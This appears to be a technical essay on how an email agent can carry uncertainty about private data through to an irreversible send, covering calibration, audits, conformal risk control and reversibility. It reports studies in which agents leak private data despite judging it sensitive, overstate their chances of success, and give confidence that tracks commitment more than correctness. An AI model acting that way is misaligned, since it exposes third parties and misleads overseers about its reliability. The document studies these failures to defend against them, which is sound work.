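*Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) reports better results for small models. In two case studies, a locally run model called Phi correctly classified about 95 per cent of weak indirect identifiers, while people got 13 to 14 per cent wrong. Classifying one phrase at a time is probably easier than working out which phrases belong together.

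Removing every phrase a detector finds may not protect the person. Oh and colleagues measured protection as the share of facts about people that another model could no longer infer from the edited text. Protection could be as low as 33 per cent even when a method had masked more than 90 per cent of the marked phrases. Methods that concentrated on one main person also left everyone else in the document more exposed, so an agent that is careful about one person's data might expose other people in the same way.

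### Recognising private data and sending it anyway

An agent can recognise that data is sensitive and still leak it. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a model 493 tasks that involved private data, with a prompt that asked for the highest level of discretion. The model recognised the data as sensitive 98.0 per cent of the time when asked directly, but leaked private details in 33.1 per cent of cases when carrying out the task. In the leaks the researchers examined, the model's written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and focused on completing the task.

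Wang and colleagues then had models list every flow of information before acting, noting the sender, the recipient, the information, the person it was about, and the terms of sharing. The models had to judge each flow and leave out the inappropriate ones. This reduced the leak rate from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent for GPT-4o and from 36.1 to 7.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek-R1 still failed in 36 cases. In 18 of them, it listed the sensitive flow but judged it acceptable. In 11, it judged the flow correctly but leaked the data anyway. It overlooked the flow in only 3, and the remaining 4 were mostly scoring problems. Better detection would still have helped. GPT-4o's leaks fell by another half, to 4.3 per cent, when it received a correct list of flows instead of making its own.

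These results are another reason to give the email tool a required field for the people concerned and have ordinary software enforce it, since the 11 cases show that a model can write down the right judgement and not follow it. But the tasks involved plainly private data, whereas Sam's note looks like a joke about a database, so outright misses may be a larger share of the failures there.

### How to measure calibration

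If an agent is well calibrated, about one in ten of the notes it gives p = 0.10 will affect somebody. Testing this requires collecting notes with known answers and comparing the agent's stated probabilities with those answers.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes *expected calibration error* as the most common measure in deep learning. The tester sorts the cases into groups by stated probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Another measure, the *Brier score*, is the average of

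(p − y)²

where y is 1 if somebody was affected and 0 if not. Lower is better for both.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If one note in ten affects somebody, an agent that gives every note a probability of 0.10 has a calibration error of zero but can't tell which ones do. The Brier score penalises this. That agent would score 0.09, while one that gave 1 to every note that affects somebody and 0 to the rest would score 0.

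A low average error can also hide a serious one. Suppose the agent gives 900 notes a probability of 0.005 of affecting somebody, when 27 of them (3 per cent) do. It gives another 100 notes a probability of 0.80, and 80 of them do. The expected calibration error is only 0.0225. But the agent sends all 900 notes without asking Ana, because 0.005 is well below the threshold for asking her, even allowing for her 20 per cent error rate. Sending them loses 2,700, while asking about them would have an expected loss of 1,440.

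### Recent evidence on stated confidence

Stated confidence is somewhat informative, but not reliable enough to use without checking. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported chance-level confidence. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

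Agents that judge their own work can be far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents before, during and after a task how likely they were to succeed. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agents had less information beforehand, but the difference was not always significant.

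*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In the experiment, models answered a question and stated their confidence, then chose whether to commit to the answer or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence was more closely related to this choice than to whether the answer was right. An agent may therefore report a low p partly because it already plans to send Ana's folder. It would be safer to get p from a separate model that isn't tasked with finishing the email.

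A poorly calibrated model may still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, then tested it on 87 of them. The model had given a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

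All four studies measured a model's confidence in its own answers or work. None tested a model's estimate of the probability that a passage affects a real person, so the results only suggest how far to trust an agent's estimate of 0.10 for Sam.

### What overconfidence does to a threshold

Overconfidence pushes stated probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's stated odds are always the square of the correct odds. For Sam's note, the correct odds are 1 to 9, so the agent states 1 to 81, a probability of about 0.012. If Ana wrongly clears 20 per cent of affected cases, the agent should ask her when p is between 0.0125 and 0.16. The correct probability, 0.1, is in that range, but the stated one is just below it, so the agent sends the note without asking. This raises the expected loss from 3 to 10.

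| Correct p | Stated p | Best action | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | Ask | Send |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | Ask | Send |
| 0.20 | 0.059 | Redact | Ask |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | Redact | Redact |

The threshold is unchanged, but the agent now sends every note with a correct p below about 0.10, eight times the intended limit. Most of the damage comes from overconfidence that nobody is affected. An agent that is too sure somebody is affected will usually redact a note it should have redacted anyway.

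A designer can correct this kind of error with *temperature scaling*, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen on cases with known answers. Here the constant is 2, which turns 1 to 81 back into 1 to 9. But Moon found that a correction fitted on one set of questions can fail on another.

The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. The agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues were best calibrated when told to look for bugs in the work instead of just assessing it. Ana's agent could similarly look for signs that Sam is a colleague before it gives a probability.

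A model's stated confidence is worth using even when it is imperfect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, when penalties were high, the models lost much more by making their own choices than they would have if an outside rule had made the choices from their stated confidence.

### Checking the passages marked "nobody"

Besides planting invented notes, a developer can estimate the number of misses by having somebody check real passages that the agent did *not* flag.

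Suppose the agent has marked 10,000 passages "nobody". A checker picks 300 of them at random, reads them carefully, and finds no misses. If 1 per cent of the passages were misses, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So the checker can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate among these passages is below about 1 per cent. In general, if a sample of n contains no misses, the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

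Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this problem in a 1983 medical journal paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites in its work on similar audits. Finding no misses in the mailbox sample does not necessarily mean all is well, because a miss rate just below 1 per cent still allows about 100 misses in 10,000 passages.

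| Passages checked | Misses found | Upper limit on the miss rate | Possible misses in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |

Lawyers use the same method when they search large collections of documents for evidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains their term *elusion*, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. If an agent correctly flagged 150 passages and missed 100 among the 10,000 it didn't flag, elusion would be only 1 per cent but recall would be 60 per cent. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that even samples of 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall. Such samples can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

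The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every miss. The human reviewers in *QuasiLeak-Bench* rarely noticed groups of clues. If a checker notices only half of the misses, the miss rate after a clean sample of 300 could be as high as 2 per cent, or 200 passages in 10,000. The sample also has to come from all the unflagged text. If it comes only from sentences that contain a name, it won't show that the agent overlooks people mentioned without one, such as "my ex".

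Another method compares the results of several detectors. Suppose 40 affected people appear in the results of exactly one detector and 20 in the results of exactly two. Anne Chao's estimator, developed for counting populations, gives 40²/(2 × 20) = 40 as the number of people all the detectors missed. If most people had appeared in the results of two or three detectors, the estimate would be much lower. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied this estimator to document review and found that it worked well in simulations. In a mailbox, the estimate would be too low if the detectors all tended to miss the same people, which is likely if they are similar language models.

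### Setting a threshold to cap the miss rate

An audit measures misses after the agent has been working for a while. *Conformal risk control* instead uses cases with known answers to set a threshold in advance, so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit. It extends *conformal prediction*, a method for attaching guarantees to a model's output. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains that conformal risk control treats the model as a black box.

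For Ana's agent, it would work as follows:

1. Collect n notes that are known to affect somebody, and have the agent give each one a score for how likely that is.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the notes that score below it. Those are the people the agent would miss.
4. Use the highest cut-off for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α.

With 199 notes and a limit of 5 per cent, the agent may miss up to 9, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next, unseen note. It also means that small test sets can't support strict limits. With fewer than 99 notes, the formula can't guarantee a miss rate of 1 per cent even if the agent misses nobody.

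*CARE* (2026), which uses the method to check medical summaries, states the theorem and its conditions. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and it must never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. Both conditions hold here. The loss is 1 if the agent misses a person and 0 if it doesn't, and a stricter threshold is a lower one, which can't make the agent miss more people.

The method's guarantee limits misses even when the scores aren't calibrated. If an agent gives a score of 0.012 when it should give 0.10, the method sets a lower cut-off. But the method doesn't limit false alarms, so poor scores make the agent flag more harmless notes. In the worst case, the cut-off is so low that the agent flags everything.

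The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate, so an agent can meet it while missing most of the people who are described but not named. Suppose 95 per cent of the affected people in the test notes are named, and the agent misses 2 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent are only described, and the agent misses 60 per cent of those. The overall miss rate is 4.9 per cent, which is within the limit.

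### Why the guarantee fails in a new inbox

Conformal risk control requires the test notes and the new note to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption is reasonable if the notes all come from the same mailbox over the same period, but not if the developer tested the agent on one company's mail and Ana works at another.

The agent that misses 2 per cent of named people and 60 per cent of described ones would miss 31 per cent of affected people in an inbox where half of them appear only in descriptions, such as one full of letters between old friends. The developer's calculation was correct for the mail it was based on, but it doesn't hold for this inbox, even though the agent and the cut-off are the same.

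Statisticians can add a correction for such differences to the promised limit, but the new limit may be too high to be useful. *Total variation distance* measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applied the method to a different screening problem and reported distances between 0.19 and 0.44 when the new cases came from a group left out of the calibration data. If Ana's agent needed a correction of 0.19, a promised limit of 5 per cent would rise to 24 per cent.

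*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) keeps the guarantee by giving more weight to test cases that resemble the new data, but it assumes the right weights are known. Calculating them for Ana's inbox would require knowing how often her mail contains nicknames, jokes and unnamed relatives, compared with the test mail. Monitoring the agent in use avoids that requirement, but guarantees for changing data generally hold only in the long run or in a weakened form, according to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025).

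In a new inbox, the agent could instead start with a much lower cut-off than the formula gives and raise it as it learns from Ana's answers. However, the agent normally asks her only about notes it has already flagged, so her answers can reveal false alarms but not misses. It should therefore also ask her about a few randomly chosen passages that it marked "nobody".

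## Carrying uncertainty into an action that cannot be undone

Ana's agent reads her folder passage by passage, in several steps, but sends it in a single email. The agent can lose its doubts about a passage before then if one step doesn't pass them on to the next. Doubts about several passages can also add up to a serious risk, even when no single passage looks risky.

### What a best guess leaves out

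Suppose an agent notices 95 per cent of the passages that affect somebody. It works out correctly who or what 90 per cent of those are about, and correctly judges the effect of sending 90 per cent of the ones that remain. If each step passes on only its best guess, and every wrong guess leads to a miss, the share of affected people who survive to the end is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77

The agent misses the other 23 per cent, although no step is wrong more than a tenth of the time.

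Multiplying is correct here because each rate covers only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that the product can be badly wrong if a developer measures each step separately. In their example, an agent's two steps each succeed half the time. The agent succeeds half the time if both steps need the same coin to land heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails, but the product is 25 per cent in both cases. Speech translation researchers met this problem in the 1990s. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* found that multiplying the components' accuracies seriously overestimated the error rate of the whole system, because the components' results depended on each other.

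Instead of a best guess, a step can pass on every candidate with its probability. For Sam's note, the list might be:

- The scheduling system: 0.90
- Sam in accounts: 0.06
- Sam in sales: 0.04

If the agent passes on only "the scheduling system", it sends the note, with an expected loss of 10. If it passes on the whole list, it can use the fact that p is 0.10 in the next step and determine that it needs to protect the note or ask a question.

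The agent can also use the list to revise its guess. Suppose it later reads that Sam in sales has a physiotherapy appointment, which is 20 times as likely if the note is about that Sam as if it isn't. The weight for Sam in sales rises from 0.04 to 0.80, and the three weights now add up to 1.76. Dividing each by that total gives 0.51 for the system, 0.03 for Sam in accounts and 0.45 for Sam in sales. The probability that somebody is affected has risen to 0.49, so the agent should redact. If the earlier step had passed on only "p = 0.10", the agent would not have known how much of the 0.10 belonged to Sam in sales.

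Long lists take more computation to process, so software often shortens them. *Cascaded Markov Models*, an older paper on analysing sentences in layers, describes a method that passes a hypothesis to the next layer if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the best one's. With a fraction of one tenth, the cut-off for Sam's note would be 0.09 and both colleagues would be removed from the list, even though the loss is 100 if either is the right one. An agent should therefore drop a candidate only if its probability multiplied by the possible loss is negligible. It should also keep an entry for "somebody else", since the Sam in the note may have left the company.

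### Methods for agents with several steps

Most research on uncertainty in language models still concerns single answers to single questions, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. Since 2024, several groups have tried to carry uncertainty through an agent's whole run.

*SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early method, combines the uncertainty of all the agent's steps into one score. It gives more weight to steps where the agent seemed to have strayed from the question or got a result that didn't fit its action. The paper reports improvements of up to 20 per cent in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5.

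*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) separated the uncertainty that arises within a step from the uncertainty that the step inherits from earlier ones. Once Ana's agent has assumed that Sam is software, it can be nearly certain that sending the note is harmless, but that certainty depends on the assumption being correct. The method samples several possible decisions at each step and estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the earlier decisions vary. It beat methods designed for single answers by 2.3 to 11 per cent in AUROC.

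*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines (2026)* links the stages of a document-searching agent in a network of probabilities, which can indicate the stage where a failure probably began. The method worked better on questions that needed several searches than on a second set, where the signals from the early stages were unreliable.

An agent can use a score to decide whether to be careful, but not to decide which Sam to check. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing the list of candidates. It passes on each possible answer with its weight and a compressed record of the model's internal state, and can reserve some weight for answers not on the list. A trained component then changes the weights as new evidence arrives. In tests with two small open models and four sets of questions, LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations. On one set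 of yes/no questions, it scored 0.80 with one of the models, compared with 0.70 for the next best method.

In these tests, the receiving step was never given the private text the candidates came from. That would be useful in a mailbox, because the step that writes an email wouldn't need to open anyone's leave records. But the candidates stay fixed after the first step, so if that step misses a colleague, no later step can add an entry for them.

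Other tests suggest caution about all such scores. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tried a range of them on five models and four sets of software-use tasks. For one model on telecom tasks, a score based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the steps, but 0.23 when taken from the first step alone. Methods adapted from SAUP, but not exact copies of it, averaged an AUROC of 0.43 on three of the task sets, which is worse than guessing. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using any of the scores as a safety gate without testing it on the model and tasks in question.

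*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification (2026)* notes that one bad step can ruin a run, so it matters how an agent combines its confidence across steps. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident in nine steps and 30 per cent confident in an early one, where it decided that Sam was software. Its lowest confidence reveals the problem, but its average of 92 per cent and its last-step confidence of 99 per cent do not.

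The scores would also come too late to stop Ana's email, because Bouchard and Chauhan calculated them all after the run had ended. The scores that often did best compared several complete runs of the same task, which Ana's agent could do only with a copy of the email tool that doesn't send anything. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the confidence that agents stated during a run did not consistently predict success better than the number of the step they had reached.

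Setting a limit for each step doesn't guarantee that the whole run will meet it either. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) studied software that finds names in a text, links them to known entries and classifies them, much as Ana's agent has to do. Each of the three stages had a threshold that about 90 per cent of texts should pass, but only 86.5 per cent of news articles passed all three. A single threshold on the worst of the three scores raised this to 96.4 per cent. As Kotte describes them, the scores measure each stage's confidence in its own first choice, so a text can pass all three stages and still have the wrong person attached to it.

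### Forty notes in one email

Suppose Ana's folder contains forty notes that might concern forty different people, each with p = 0.01. As before, Ana wrongly clears 20 per cent of the notes that affect somebody. Every note is below the 0.0125 at which the agent should ask about it, so an agent that judges the notes one at a time sends them all. If the doubts are independent, the probability that the email exposes at least one person is

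1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33

If the same doubt applies to all forty notes, the probability that the email exposes anyone stays at about 1 per cent. For example, the notes might all come from a list headed "surgery", which is either a hospital list or a database maintenance plan, so the email would expose forty people or nobody. If there are ten independent doubts, each covering four notes, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. An agent that doesn't know how the doubts are related can conclude only that the probability is between 1 per cent, the figure for a single note, and 40 per cent, the sum for all forty.

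The expected number of people exposed is 0.4 in all these cases. If the losses simply add up, the expected losses are therefore the same too:

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sends all the notes | 40 × 0.01 × 100 | 40 |
| Asks about each note separately | 40 × (1 + 20 × 0.01) | 48 |
| Redacts all the notes | 40 × 0.99 × 5 | 198 |
| Asks one question about the folder | 1 + 40 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 100 | 9 |

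If the agent can only send the notes or ask forty questions, judging each note separately still gives the right answer, because forty interruptions would lose more than they saved, even with the 33 per cent risk. Asking one question about the whole folder is much better, because the interruption then loses only 1/40 per note. Asking once is better than sending when 1/40 + 20p < 100p, which holds for any p above about 0.0003.

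The figure of 9 depends on Ana reading a list of forty notes as carefully as she reads one, which she probably won't. But even if the list took five times as much of her time and she wrongly cleared 80 per cent of the affected notes, the expected loss would be 5 + 32 = 37, slightly less than sending without asking. The agent can make her job easier by grouping the notes by the reason for doubt. If they all come from the "surgery" list, she only has to say what that list is.

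The loss from sending a folder of notes can be smaller or larger than the sum of the losses from each note. If all forty notes mention the same operation of Sam's, the contractor learns nothing more from the fortieth than from the first. If the same doubt applies to every note, sending them all has an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.2 for asking. But notes that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together, as the three emails about Priya did. The agent should therefore estimate the loss from what the contractor will know after reading the whole folder.

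Ana's employer might instead want to limit the chance that an email exposes anyone, regardless of how many people it would expose. The agent would then decide by the joint probability. With a limit of 5 per cent per email, it could send the forty notes that depend on one doubt, but not the forty independent ones. One question about the independent notes would still leave a risk of 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or 7.7 per cent. To meet the limit, the agent could ask about 25 notes, which leaves 4.9 per cent, and redact the other 15. This would raise the expected loss from 9 to about 80.

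If the probabilities differ from note to note, the agent can add notes from the lowest probability up, as long as the sum stays within the limit. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering (2026)* uses this calculation to find the maximum number of documents a cheap model could sort alone within an error budget. The sum is a safe check for Ana's agent because the probability of at least one exposure cannot exceed it, however the doubts are related.

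### The value of waiting

Economists worked out in the 1970s why people should be slower to take irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it after learning that building would have been better, but an owner who builds can't restore the land after learning that it was worth more wild. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, which owners overlook if they ignore the chance to learn. Claude Henry described the same effect in 1974. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the step is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn.

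Sam's note meets the first two conditions. Suppose Ana is on her flight and nobody else can answer. The IT department will publish its maintenance schedule in an hour, and there is an even chance that it will settle whether "the surgery" is a database migration. Waiting loses 1. If the schedule settles the matter, the agent takes the right action and loses nothing more. If it doesn't, p is still 0.10 and the agent redacts, with an expected loss of 4.5. The expected loss from waiting is

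1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.25

That is lower than the 4.5 from redacting now. Waiting loses 1, but what the agent may learn is worth 2.25, so the net gain from waiting is 1.25. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) similarly distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of keeping the option open.

Waiting would have no such value if the agent could undo the email. Suppose it would always discover a mistake in time to take the folder back before anyone read it, at a loss of 2. Sending at once would then have an expected loss of only 0.10 × 2 = 0.2.

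Instead of holding up the whole folder, the agent can send everything except the line about Sam and add that line later if it turns out to be about software. If a late line loses 1 and a missing line still loses 5, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) = 2.7, which is better than waiting with the whole folder. Redaction keeps the choice open because the agent can add the line later but can't take it back once the contractor has read it. If the agent has a good vaguer wording, with an expected loss of 1.45, it should use that immediately. Even an answer that involved no waiting could then save no more than 1.45, and a 50% chance of an answer would save less than waiting loses.

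Lin and colleagues recommend using *intervention advantage* to decide when a person should step in, because opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong recipient may be equally likely mistakes, but only the first is easy to reverse. Intervention advantage is the expected result if someone intervenes minus the expected result if the agent carries on. Before the agent sends Sam's note, asking Ana lowers the expected loss from 10 to 3, an advantage of 7. Once the agent has sent it, her answer can do little except help her warn Sam. Agents don't seem to distinguish by themselves between actions that are easy to reverse and those that aren't, since those in the AGENTABSTAIN tests were no more careful before actions that changed something than before writing a report.

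If the agent could always wait again on the same terms, it would make the same choice each time and never send the folder. In practice, it usually learns less and loses more with each further wait. If each wait loses 1, waiting again is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above 1/4.5, or about 22 per cent. The agent needs a deadline and a fallback. For Sam's note, the fallback is to leave out the line. When waiting could hurt someone, as with the pupil's nut allergy, the deadline may be immediate.

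### Drafts, delayed emails and deleted files

Software companies offer many ways to take something back, and they differ in what they restore. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for truly restoring an earlier state:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever acted can put it back without needing anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

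An email to a contractor fails the third condition as soon as it arrives. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in the least reversible of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

| What the agent does | What Ana can still change | What she can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a draft | Everything, because nothing has left | The delay for the contractor |
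| Schedules the email for later | Everything, until the timer runs out | Everything, if she doesn't look in time |
| Sends it, then recalls it | Perhaps the copy in the contractor's mailbox | What the contractor has read, copied or forwarded |
| Moves a message to the bin | The deletion, until the bin empties | The loss, once it has |

Recalling an email may remove the message, but it can't undo the disclosure if the contractor has already read the line about Sam's operation, perhaps in a phone notification. A recall may also make them curious about what the email said. An agent should therefore treat sending as final when it calculates the expected loss.

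If Ana does nothing, a draft stays unsent but a delayed email goes out. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that she looks at a delayed email in time, and that she then catches 80 per cent of the notes that affect somebody. The delay lowers the expected loss of sending Sam's note from 10 to 7.6, which is still worse than redacting it. A thirty-second delay would reduce the loss by almost nothing while she is on a plane.

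Recoverable deletion is more useful, because deleting a message doesn't inform anybody. In the earlier example, the message about Sam and Lee had an expected loss of 5 if deleted, since Sam might need it as evidence, and 4 if kept. If three fifths of such needs came up while the message was still in the bin, the expected loss from deleting it would fall to 2. (This ignores the small risk to Lee while someone can still restore the message.) But once the bin empties, the deletion becomes permanent without anybody deciding that it should. The agent should resolve its uncertainty before then or move the message somewhere safer.

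Restoring a file or retrying a request can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, those edits disappeared. Zhang and Liu (2026) warn in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* that an agent which repeats a failed request may do the same thing twice, because the first attempt may have worked before the error appeared. If the email tool reports an error, Ana's agent should check the sent folder before trying again. A second email might also include a line that she has since asked it to remove.

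It isn't always obvious which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with the help of AI suggestions, his rating matched the original for only 75, and he judged 67 of the other 73 less reversible. Their software therefore puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the least reversible class. Developers have also done little to make agents' mistakes repairable. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered effects outside the agent.

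### A thousand small risks

An agent with a risk of 0.1 per cent per action may seem safe, but it may act thousands of times a year. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one miss in 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

To keep that probability below 5 per cent, the risk per action would have to be about 0.005 per cent. Under the 3/n rule for audits, a checker could confirm a rate that low only by reading nearly 60,000 randomly chosen passages without finding a miss.

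If losses are additive, this accumulation doesn't change what the agent should do with the next note, for the same reason it didn't with the forty. Over 1,000 actions, the one expected exposure loses 100, while asking a separate question about each action would lose at least 1,000. The accumulation does matter if a limit covers a longer period, or if the same contractor receives something every week and can combine the pieces.

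Software can keep track of some of this without a file on each person. Waghmare and Sufi's program puts sending in the least reversible class once the agent has read any data in that session, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which an attacker had manipulated an agent, and could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. The program would have paused all 29 actions for approval, while a simpler rule would have paused 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the program would have added nine requests for approval. However, the whole improvement came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, and none of these runs tested honest mistakes about who a note concerns.

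An office could also set a monthly risk budget for each recipient. The agent would estimate each email's probability of exposing somebody and add it to the recipient's total. Once the contractor's total reached 0.5, the agent would have to ask about or protect every doubtful passage. The agent could do this without knowing whose data was involved, but people would be protected unevenly, because a colleague whose note came up on the 28th would get more protection than one whose note came up on the 3rd. The budget also can't limit the total risk to Sam in particular.

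### From the candidate list to the action

For a single action, such as sending Ana's folder, the agent can carry its doubts through in these steps:

1. List every passage that may concern somebody, including people whom it describes without naming. For each passage, record the candidates and their probabilities, with entries for "nobody" and "somebody not on this list".
2. Correct the probabilities using similar mail with known answers, and update them when a later passage bears on them. Keep any candidate whose probability multiplied by the possible loss could still change the decision.
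3. Group the passages that turn on the same doubt, and those that reveal more together than separately.
4. Describe what the action will do: who receives what, what they may already know, who could reverse it, and until when. If it is unclear whether anyone could reverse the action, treat it as irreversible.
5. Rule out every option that breaks a fixed limit, such as a refusal by the person concerned, a legal duty, or an employer's cap on the risk of exposing anybody. For a cap, use the joint probability, or the sum if the relation between the doubts is unknown. If the cap covers a month, include the risk from earlier emails.
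6. Work out the expected loss of each remaining option for the action as a whole. Include any harm that waiting would do to the affected person, and allow for the user's mistakes.
7. Choose the option with the lowest expected loss:
   - Proceed if the action is best as it stands. Just before sending, check that the recipient, the attachments and any approval are still the ones the agent assessed.
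   - Delay if an answer is likely to arrive in time and is worth more than the wait. Set a deadline and decide in advance what to do if no answer comes.
   - Protect the doubtful passages if the rest of the work can go ahead without them. With Ana on her flight, the agent sends the folder with a vaguer line about Sam, or without the line, and adds the detail later if Sam turns out to be software.
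   - Ask if the user probably knows the answer and it could change the decision. Put one question for each doubt, starting with the one that could do the most harm.
   - Stop if every other option is worse or breaks a limit. Leave the action undone, and tell the user which fact is missing and who could supply it.
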